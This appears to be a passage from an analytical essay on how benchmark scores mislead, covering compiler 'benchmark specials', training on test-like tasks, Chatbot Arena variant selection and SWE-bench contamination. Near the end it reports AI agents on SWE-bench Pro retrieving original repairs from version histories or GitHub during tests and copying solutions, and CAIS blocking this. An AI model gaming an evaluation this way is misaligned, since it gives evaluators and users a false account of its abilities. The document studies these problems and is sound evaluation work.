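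The clause, as printed in the TPC-A specification by the TPC (1994), prohibits anything whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". It covers prices as well as technology, and treats discounts of more than 25 percent on small orders as suspect. To judge a feature, the TPC asks whether:

- the vendor documents, supports and promotes it like its other products;
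- restrictions limit its use outside TPC benchmarks;
- it exploits the limited nature of the benchmark's transactions;
- it fits poorly into the larger product;
- it demands unusual expertise;
- customers in the relevant market use it, or there is evidence that they will.

No single answer is decisive. The TPC decides on the "clear preponderance" of the evidence and does not need certainty.

Discrete transactions would have done badly on several of these questions. Their restrictions were severe, they matched the benchmark's transaction closely, and Oracle's manual recommended them for "sophisticated users with large databases". In Oracle's favour, the feature was available and the manual explained it, although the Standish Group called the documentation poor. The best defence would have been a list of customers who used it. Clause 0.2 took effect in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew all its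 results by October without testing the option against the new rule. Oracle still listed discrete transactions in its manual for Oracle8i, the version that later set the TPC-D records, which shows that the feature remained in the product but not that anyone used it.

### The Intel compiler

In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to many results for its CPU 2017 benchmark. The vendors had used an Intel compiler that gave special treatment to xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. The warning, which appears on a result for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023), says the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimization.

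Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* identifies the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0. SPEC's notice does not use the word "invalidate". SPEC left the results in the database "for historical reference", with the scores unchanged. Intel replied that it respected the decision and was focused on "real world workload performance", as quoted in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. The reply did not dispute the finding or explain the optimization.

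TechRadar also repeats an estimate by the hardware site Phoronix that the optimization raised the overall integer score by about 9 percent in the speed test, which runs one copy of each program, and by about 4 percent in the throughput test, which runs many at once. Each score is a geometric mean of the results from ten programs. To produce these gains on its own, xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test and about 1.5 times as fast in the throughput test.

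ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports the view that the gain came from the compiler. It compares a server with an older Intel chip and a compiler that included the optimization to one with a newer, faster chip and a later compiler that didn't. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, but that is unlikely to explain why the newer one was slower on only one program.

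IBM had compiled matrix300 and nasa7 with settings that it didn't use for the other programs. The xFusion result was a "base" score, for which SPEC requires the same settings for every program in a given language. That rule did not prevent the Intel optimization, because the special treatment was built into the compiler.

### SPEC's four tests

The SPEC CPU 2026 rules define a "benchmark special" as a method tuned so closely to one of SPEC's programs that it has no reasonable use in real software written independently of the benchmark. The rules set out four tests. Tests A and B are meant to be objective, while C and D call for judgment.

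Test A looks for evidence that a method depends on the benchmark itself. A method meets it in any of three ways:

1. It recognizes the benchmark by a signature and responds to SPEC-specific information, such as a file name, a path or the name of a variable.
2. The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input or output, or an already processed version of the code.
3. The method depends on information that its makers could have obtained only from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

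SPEC allows several practices that might otherwise seem to fall under the third item. Testers may try many combinations of compiler settings and choose the fastest. Software may also check the hardware's properties at run time, or use mathematical identities such as x × 1 = x.

Test B measures whether the method also improves performance outside the benchmark. The vendor takes a section of a real program written independently of the benchmark and runs it ten times with the method on and ten times with it off. The method passes if the median performance improves by more than 1.75 percent. If the median time without the method is 100 seconds, a median of 98 seconds with it passes because speed improves by about 2 percent, while 98.5 seconds fails because the improvement is only about 1.5 percent. Using the median prevents one unusually slow run, perhaps caused by another task on the computer,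 from deciding the outcome.

A vendor needs only one such program, so the threshold is low. The difficulty lies in finding a program that qualifies. It must be widely used for meaningful work, nobody may have altered it to resemble a SPEC benchmark, and SPEC must be able to inspect its code and test inputs. The outcome depends on both tests:

| Evidence of dependence on the benchmark (A) | Evidence of benefit elsewhere (B) | Result |
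|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Benchmark special |
| No | Yes | Not a benchmark special |
| Yes | Yes | Judge by C and D |
| No | No | Judge by C and D |

Test C lists signs that a method is a special. The method may require conditions so specific that real programs would hardly ever meet them, or it may be too specialized to make real programs faster even when it runs. Test D lists signs that a method is not a special. For example, it may help very different pieces of code, including other SPEC programs, or the maintainers of a recognized community compiler may have accepted it. An improvement of more than 1.75 percent in a program written just to demonstrate the method also counts, but it carries less weight than such an improvement in a real program. If the method contains a "magic number", such as a fixed block size, a similar value should be close to the best choice for at least one real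 program. SPEC can still review borderline cases.

There is no evidence against cache blocking in matrix300 under test A. KAP restructured loops according to how they used memory, and neither Case's account nor the textbook's suggests that it recognized matrix300 by name or contained its code. The textbook says that the compiler produced its gain by rearranging the loops, and it could do the same with similar loops in any program. IBM's special settings for matrix300 and nasa7 do not count against it under this test, since SPEC allows testers to search for good settings.

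Nobody published the ten-run comparison that test B requires, but an engineering program that multiplies large matrices would very probably pass. If the vendor could not find such a program, the committee would apply tests C and D, and the improvement in nasa7 and the many other programs with suitable loops would support the vendor's case. Either way, cache blocking is not a benchmark special, although it did make the SPECmark misleading. The four tests are for judging methods, but the problem with matrix300 was its weight in the average, which SPEC could correct only by changing the suite.

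The tests give a different result for the Intel optimization. SPEC found that it used prior knowledge of the code and data, which the third part of test A covers, and that it had "narrow applicability", which test C covers. SPEC ruled under the CPU 2017 rules and did not publish a test-by-test account. Under the 2026 rules, Intel could have responded by presenting an independent program that the optimization sped up, and the case would then have gone to tests C and D.

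The TPC and SPEC would have judged Oracle's discrete transactions by different criteria. The programmer had to switch the feature on, so it did not detect TPC-A, and there is no clear evidence for test A. SPEC's rules would then have allowed the feature if one real application gained measurably from it. The TPC would still have considered, under Clause 0.2, how many customers used the feature and how hard it was to use.

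### The 111-fold rise in TPC-A

Even without benchmark specials, scores can rise much faster than the performance customers get. The highest TPC-A result was 3,692 transactions per second, about 111 times the first one, from July 1990. Shanley asks whether real systems improved that much and answers that they did not. He gives four reasons for the increase:

- Companies rushed out the first results for prestige and had hardly optimized them.
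- Hardware and software became faster.
- Vendors fixed performance faults that the benchmark had exposed.
- Vendors learned from each other how to run the test well.

Customers benefit from the second and third causes, but they gain little from the first and fourth unless they can tune their own systems as thoroughly. Shanley does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the scores alone don't determine it. If all four had contributed equally, each would have multiplied the score by about 3.2, and the two that help customers would together account for a tenfold improvement.

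The first system cost $25,500 per transaction per second, or about $840,000 in all. The record system cost $4,873 per transaction per second, or about $18 million in all. Most of the 111-fold rise in performance therefore accompanied a 21-fold rise in total cost. Performance per dollar improved about fivefold, and some of that may also have come from better tuning.

TPC-B used the same banking transaction, but its highest score rose only 19-fold, from 103 to 2,025. Its first result came out about a year after TPC-A's, so vendors had already had some practice. Dixit estimated at the time that processor performance was more than doubling every year. An extra year at that rate would explain only part of the gap between 19-fold and TPC-A's 111-fold. The rest must come from other differences, such as how well vendors had prepared for the first test and how large a system they chose for the last.

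If a model's score on a coding benchmark doubles in a year, its developer may have trained a more capable model, fixed a fault in how it used tools, spent more on each attempt, or learned which instructions suit the test. The earlier score may also have been low because its evaluators put little effort into elicitation. The difference between the two published scores combines all of these effects.

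### Applying the tests to a trained model

SPEC's test B works because an engineer can usually switch off one compiler optimization and leave the rest alone. Evaluators can do the same with much of the software around a model. If a developer adds a special prompt or a search tool, evaluators can run independent tasks with and without it and measure the difference. They can't do this with training, because nobody can reliably remove what a model learned from one set of practice problems and keep the rest.

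An outside evaluator can still check for signature detection, the first part of test A, by renaming the files, reordering the answer choices and rewording the questions without making them harder. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on features of the original test. It would not prove that anyone intended this, since a model can learn to rely on such features from its training data. Checking the other two parts of test A requires access to that data. A developer can search it for the benchmark's questions and answers, but outsiders usually can't.

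For test B, a developer can compare copies of the model saved before and after a stage of training. This shows the effect of the whole stage, which may have included thousands of kinds of problem. To isolate one group of problems, the developer would have to repeat the stage without them and test both versions on independent tasks. That is the closest equivalent to switching off an optimization, but it can be expensive and requires access to the model's weights and training data. Even then, the remaining problems may affect the model differently without the removed ones.

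The 1.75 percent threshold would also need to change. A compiler engineer measures the same program repeatedly, and its running time varies little. If a model scores 50 percent on 1,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 percentage points, while a 1.75 percent improvement in that score is only 0.9 points. Running the same questions ten times would reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but it would not show whether another 1,000 questions would give the same result. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions helps, as does using more questions.

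Tests C and D transfer more easily, because they check whether a gain extends to tasks that differ from the benchmark. The size of the gain also matters, but test B doesn't take it into account. Suppose a stage of training raises a model's score on a coding benchmark from 50 to 60 percent, but raises its score on a large set of newly written coding tasks only from 50 to 51. The second gain is 2 percent of the original score, enough to pass test B if the evaluator measures it precisely. A company that expected the ten-point improvement in its own work would still get only about a tenth of it.

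## Training a model for the tested kind of task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. For a multiple-choice test, the developer can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, and for a test of repairing faulty software, on thousands of similar repair tasks built for the purpose. The score may rise sharply even though a search of the training data for copied questions would find nothing.

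### Practice runs under SPEC's rules

Processor benchmarks allow a form of practice called *feedback-directed optimization*. A compiler builds a program, runs it on sample input and records its behavior, such as which of two branches it usually takes. It then rebuilds the program to make the common paths faster. The program gains speed if the real input resembles the sample.

The rules for CPU 2026 keep practice separate from the test. Vendors may collect feedback only from the training input that SPEC supplies, though they may repeat the cycle of building and running as often as they like. The benefit can count only toward the optional "peak" score, for which vendors choose settings program by program, and not toward the base score, which every published result must include. The base score is meant to represent a user who wants speed but would rather not develop training inputs or tune each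 program.

A buyer can therefore compare how systems score without any practice, and knows that the practice behind the peak scores used the same material for every system. But language-model developers choose their own practice material, seldom publish all of it, and can't easily supply a base score for a model that hasn't practiced on it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought practice made most AI scores a poor guide to intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned chess, so we can infer that the person is good at learning. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays well. Chollet (2019) wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers could "buy" any level of skill if they had unlimited training data or unlimited knowledge to build in.

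Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of many situations in a video game. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. More practice games fill in the gaps, so the table eventually plays very well, but it never gets better at anything except this game. He also pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

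Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Psychologists who study animals similarly consider an animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the equipment before they credit it with an ability, as *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains.

One objection is that users, such as the city in the building-code example, care about a system's skill regardless of how the system acquired it. Chollet conceded that skill is the right measure when users want only the task exactly as specified. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions his definition, doubting that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises the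 definition for removing the advantage of companies with the most data.

Much of this disagreement depends on how closely the user's future tasks resemble the benchmark. The break-even formula for precomputation represents this resemblance as *p*, the share of later uses that benefit from the preparation. The city's *p* is close to 1. For a company that wants one assistant for all kinds of tasks, *p* may be low, and nobody can determine it from the benchmark score.

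Fresh questions alone don't reveal *p*. Chollet noted that some researchers tested game-playing programs on levels the programs had never seen, but developers could use the generator that made those levels to produce as many practice levels as they wanted. In his terms, the test levels were new samples of a known task.

### Equal practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined how much of the recent improvement in language models came from this kind of practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, they tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

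They divided the models at November 2023 because developers had begun around then to describe training methods that drew on knowledge of the tests. Some added question-and-answer data to pretraining, and others reworded their training text to look more like test questions. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data partly by the benchmark scores they produced, which can favour test-like text even if nobody looks for it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a later method that selects such text directly, using a classifier to rank documents by their similarity to benchmark examples so that the developer can keep only the top 10 percent of the text.

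To compare newer and older models at equal pretraining compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

*A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, *c* is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage after allowing for compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

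The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used three passes through about 600,000 mathematical problems, or 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining used about 26,000 times as many tokens as those three passes combined. After the extra training, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests.

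Further experiments make practice a convincing explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to copies of the older models and left the originals alone, which produced a gap much like the one between old and new models. The gap disappeared when they trained both groups further.

The other experiment changed only the form of the questions. Researchers normally score ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which of several possible answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models did no better than older ones in that format, but they did much better when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the gap between newer and older models disappeared when the options were no longer listed. Newer models therefore seem to have become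 better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had memorized leaked MMLU answers, they would probably have kept some advantage in the other format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because practising on 600,000 mathematical problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. If so, the older models caught up by learning something useful, and the newer models' 19-point lead was a real difference in what the models could do as released. The experiment shows that the lead was easy to reproduce, but it may still have been useful to someone who needed the problems solved.

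The adjustment also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Before the extra training, every model in the Pythia family did no better than guessing, while the Qwen 1.5 family seemed clearly superior. Afterwards, the two families scored about equally well for their pretraining compute. The best score for a given amount of compute had also improved less since November 2023 than it first appeared: the area between the earlier and later curves of best score against compute shrank to a sixth of its original size.

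Practice also affected claims about *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Older models beat guessing on MMLU only after about 10²² operations of pretraining. With 64,000 practice examples, they did so after about 6 × 10²⁰, and scores rose much more steadily with compute. Some of the apparent suddenness had occurred because small models couldn't handle the format.

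### Later tests of the remedy

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal practice into a general method. They observed that benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often rank models differently, but found that the rankings agree better if every model first receives the same training for each benchmark. They describe the result as a measure of a model's potential. They still recommend ordinary testing for people who want to know how a model performs as supplied.

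Giving models equal practice requires suitable material, and an evaluator's choice of material could change the outcome of a comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percent depending on the collection.

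The alternative uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts the benchmark's questions repeatedly, without the answer key, and training rewards answers that match its most common answer to each question. The choice of first question changed accuracy by less than 1 percent.

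Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the published scores, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. The lead nearly vanished after all the models received equal training for the tested kind of task. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so equal training doesn't bring every model to the same score.

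This method trains a model on the same questions that later determine its score. SPEC's rules prohibit something similar. Software may use data from a timed run to speed up the program during that run, but the data may not affect a later run of the same benchmark. Wang and Heckel checked whether models had merely adapted to particular questions by training them on half of MATH500 and comparing their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the questions they were trained on.

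### Training environments that resemble benchmarks

For models that act as agents, practice usually takes place in an *environment*, a set of tasks with the software needed to attempt them and check the results. Coding benchmarks are a natural template for these environments, since each task gives the model a real software project with a fault, and automatic tests check the repair. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a shift from building such tasks for evaluation to building them for training. SWE-Gym, an early open collection, had 2,438 tasks. SWE-smith generated faults automatically to produce about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

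The choice of training environments can affect a score as much as a new model might. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes training identical models on different collections of environments and testing them in the same way. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 62.4 percent of the test tasks after training on one collection and 50.2 percent after training on another.

Developers can screen these environments for leaked questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Both the training tasks and those in Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks compared, require a model to work through a computer's command line. The screen is designed to catch copied questions, so it doesn't remove practice on the same kind of work.

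*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) provides the best evidence that such practice helps beyond its targets. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved a model's results on all six benchmarks tested. Four were released after the researchers had collected the training data, and scores on those rose by 7.6 to 20 points. Scores on the two benchmarks closest to the training tasks rose by 4.7 and 14.6 points. If the model had learned only habits specific to particular benchmarks, its scores on the newer ones should have risen much less.

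Some of these gains come from only a few tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model went from solving none of the 66 tasks to solving five. Four of the six benchmarks also used the same simple scaffold as the training, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to a different one. Only SWE-Marathon, which requires hours of work on each task, was both new and run with an unfamiliar scaffold, and the model solved four more tasks on it than before. The pooled result for the newer benchmarks would still be very unlikely by chance (p-value 0.004). It supports a *p* well above zero for other coding work, but is little evidence about work that isn't coding.

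If training for one task does not harm performance on others, that is weaker evidence that the model learned transferable skills. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) found that training for one application left scores on code editing, mathematics, long documents and several other skills steady or slightly higher. The paper describes this as consistent with learning transferable skills, but steady scores are also consistent with a model learning only that application while keeping the skills it already had.

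### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark by making several versions and releasing the one with the highest score. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena (now called Arena), where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model.

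*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test unreleased models on the site under code names and did not have to publish the results. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for images is included. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

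Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and the limited number of votes gives each measured rating a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each variant has about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least 2σ too high, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46 percent. On average, the best of the 27 scores about 2σ too high. This average is about 0.6σ for two variants, 1.5σ for ten and 2.2σ for 50, so the first few variants add the most.

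Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that picks its highest score benefits from this noise. With a standard error of 11, the best of 27 identical variants would rate about 22 points too high.

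LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same answer if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from their simulations, about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27, well above the noise between identical copies, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences among the variants.

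Suppose the variants' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of τ. The highest-rated of the 27 variants then scores about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the average variant. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. If τ and σ are both 11, the chosen variant looks about 31 points better than average, and about half of that lead is real.

Collecting new votes after a company has chosen a variant removes the luck from that variant's rating. In 2025, LMArena promised to mark ratings as provisional until enough new votes had come in, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a similar label to every model that a company tested privately before release. Arena still allows companies to test multiple variants and shares the results with them privately.

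Part of the lead is real, but the two sides disagree about its value. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences. This is true for a product whose customers resemble the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues point out that these visitors lean toward software developers and like puzzles. A variant chosen for their taste may have no advantage in other work, such as answering letters for an insurance company.

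Private testing also gives companies material to train on, because a company that runs its own model for the site sees every question the model receives. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on data that was 0, 30 or 70 percent Arena conversations. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the versions beat a fixed opponent 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time, respectively. Their MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

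The researchers concluded that the gains were highly specific to Arena. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't establish a gain among human voters. The MMLU comparison is also weak, because training on conversations would hardly be expected to improve scores on a test of factual knowledge. A better check would have used conversations from a different service.

### Three remedies

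An evaluator who suspects that practice explains a score can ask developers to disclose their training, give every model the same training, or test the models on an unfamiliar kind of task. Invented results for two models show how the choice affects a comparison:

| | As supplied | After equal practice | On an unfamiliar kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 82% | 50% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% | 41% |

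B is the better choice for a customer who wants to use a model immediately for the tested task. A company that plans to train the model further on its own examples has a slight reason to prefer A, and a company whose work is very different from the tested task has a stronger reason to prefer it.

With disclosure alone, readers still have only the first column, plus an explanation. If B's developer says it trained B on 50,000 similar tasks, readers know to be careful but can't calculate how much to subtract from B's score. Disclosure works much better for private variants. A reader who knows the number of variants and the standard error can estimate how much luck raised the best score, and a reader who has all the scores can also see how much the variants differed. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of variants at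 a time, such as three.

Equal practice produces the second column. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organizers let everyone do so instead of banning it. Evaluators can use this remedy without finding out what a developer did, but they need enough suitable material and permission to train the models, which outside evaluators often lack for commercial ones. For agents, equal practice could mean building thousands of working environments. It also hides B's 18-point lead, which is what the first customer is paying for.

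Unfamiliar tasks come closest to Chollet's question, but a model that scores poorly on them may either lack the ability or have it and misunderstand what the test requires. Wang and Heckel found this ambiguity in a benchmark of hospital cases, where models scored poorly without special preparation but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. Evaluators can reduce the problem by explaining the format and giving every model a few worked examples.

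A task also stops being unfamiliar once developers start to train for it. Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to measure how well a system handles problems its developers had not anticipated. OpenAI later trained its o3 model on some of the corpus's public puzzles.

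## Contamination: answers seen in training or found during the test

Practice on similar tasks can raise a score even if the model has never seen the test itself. *Contamination* means that the model has had access to the test's questions or answers, in training or during the test. Its effect on the score depends on how many items the model had access to and how much the access helped. Let *c* be the share of items affected, a₁ the model's accuracy on those items with access, and a₀ its accuracy on the same items without it. Then:

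rise in the score = c(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a tenth of a test's questions have leaked, and a model gets 95 percent of the leaked questions right. If it would have got 60 percent of them right without the leak, the leak adds 3.5 points to its overall score. If it would have got 93 percent right, the leak adds only 0.2 points. Evaluators can sometimes estimate the share of questions that leaked, but it is harder to estimate how the model would have done on them without the leak, because evaluators can't remove what it learned from them.

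### Questions, answers and discussion

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to fix a known bug in a public program. If the model has seen only a description of the bug, it still has to work out the fix. Its score reflects some real ability, but may not predict well how it would do on other bugs, since the developer could have prepared it for this one. If the model has seen the fix, it may just repeat it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it could have found the fix itself.

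Discussion of the fault is harder to judge. A model that has read the program's release notes may have one decisive detail and still need to work out the rest. A programmer who follows the project would also know that detail. This would be a problem for a researcher studying how models handle unfamiliar code, though perhaps not for a customer who wants help with that program.

A model with web access may also find the published repair during the test. The score then depends on that run, and the same model could do worse without web access or on a customer's own faults, which have no published repair.

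*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. Keeping a test private keeps the questions themselves out of the training data. It doesn't help if the test writers drew the questions from published material that the model was trained on, such as medical case reports. Nor does it help if the training data includes the outcome the model must predict or many questions built on the same template, or if the model finds the answer during the test.

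### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair. Its solution must pass the tests that accompanied the original repair, and the model cannot see those tests. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, each of which was reviewed by three experts.

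In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

To look for memorized repairs, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, original repair and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared. When the evidence looked strong, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the information away. Staff also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

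All three models reproduced material from some of the tasks, but the published examples vary in strength, and Gemini's is the most convincing. Given only the task's identifier, it described a fault in how Django, a web framework, checks usernames, and it supplied the corrected pattern with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line addition to Django's login code, but it had already been told in the prompt that the program shouldn't query the database when there is no username. A good programmer could guess much of the repair from that.

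Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The original repair had deleted those lines, so they must have been in Astropy's public code before the repair. Claude could have memorized them from that code without seeing the repair.

OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks that each model could reproduce. The examples show that c was above zero, but not how much contamination raised any model's score.

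To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
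- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

OpenAI had picked tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty.

Unfair tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises scores. A model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test that a skilled programmer would fail, so such tests can help expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the release notes.

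Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, so a model that solved 31 extra tasks from memory would appear to have made half a year's progress.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had probed that benchmark for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word.

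The next day a post on the LessWrong forum, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit relied partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address, so neither checked this. Another task's tests came from a version of a program that contained a mistake, so a correct solution failed. A reader who had checked the whole set commented that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

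OpenAI carried out its own audit and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent.

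Meanwhile, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that scores 80.3 percent passes about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. In some cases, a lenient test probably accepted an incomplete solution. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the description. These cases can't be told apart from the score alone.

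Models could also look up answers during SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found that agents could search the project's version history for the original repair or download the repaired code from GitHub. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS moved the history to a hidden folder until grading and blocked GitHub's main addresses. CAIS warned that more powerful models might still get around these measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the histories.

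### Detecting contamination in training

A developer can search its training data for the test's text, usually by cutting each question into short runs of words and looking for the same runs in the data. This *text overlap* method finds exact copies but easily misses paraphrases and translations.

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, but they could search that of Soofi S, an open German model that Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) present in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Its developers trained it on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks and relied on file labels to exclude the test questions. But GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no separate practice set, and Hugging Face, which hosts it, labels all of its questions "train". The developers therefore trained the model on rephrased GPQA test questions, in both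 English and German.

The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the model's training data contained GPQA questions and that nobody noticed during training. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but its other scores were improving in much the same way. Outsiders found the questions after the developers released the data. The developers then removed GPQA from their comparison with other models, which left the ranking unchanged.

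Evaluators without access to the training data can use a *completion probe*. They give the model the beginning of a question and check whether it supplies the rest word for word. If the text is long and hard to guess, a match is good evidence that the model saw it in training. A failed probe does little to rule out exposure, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

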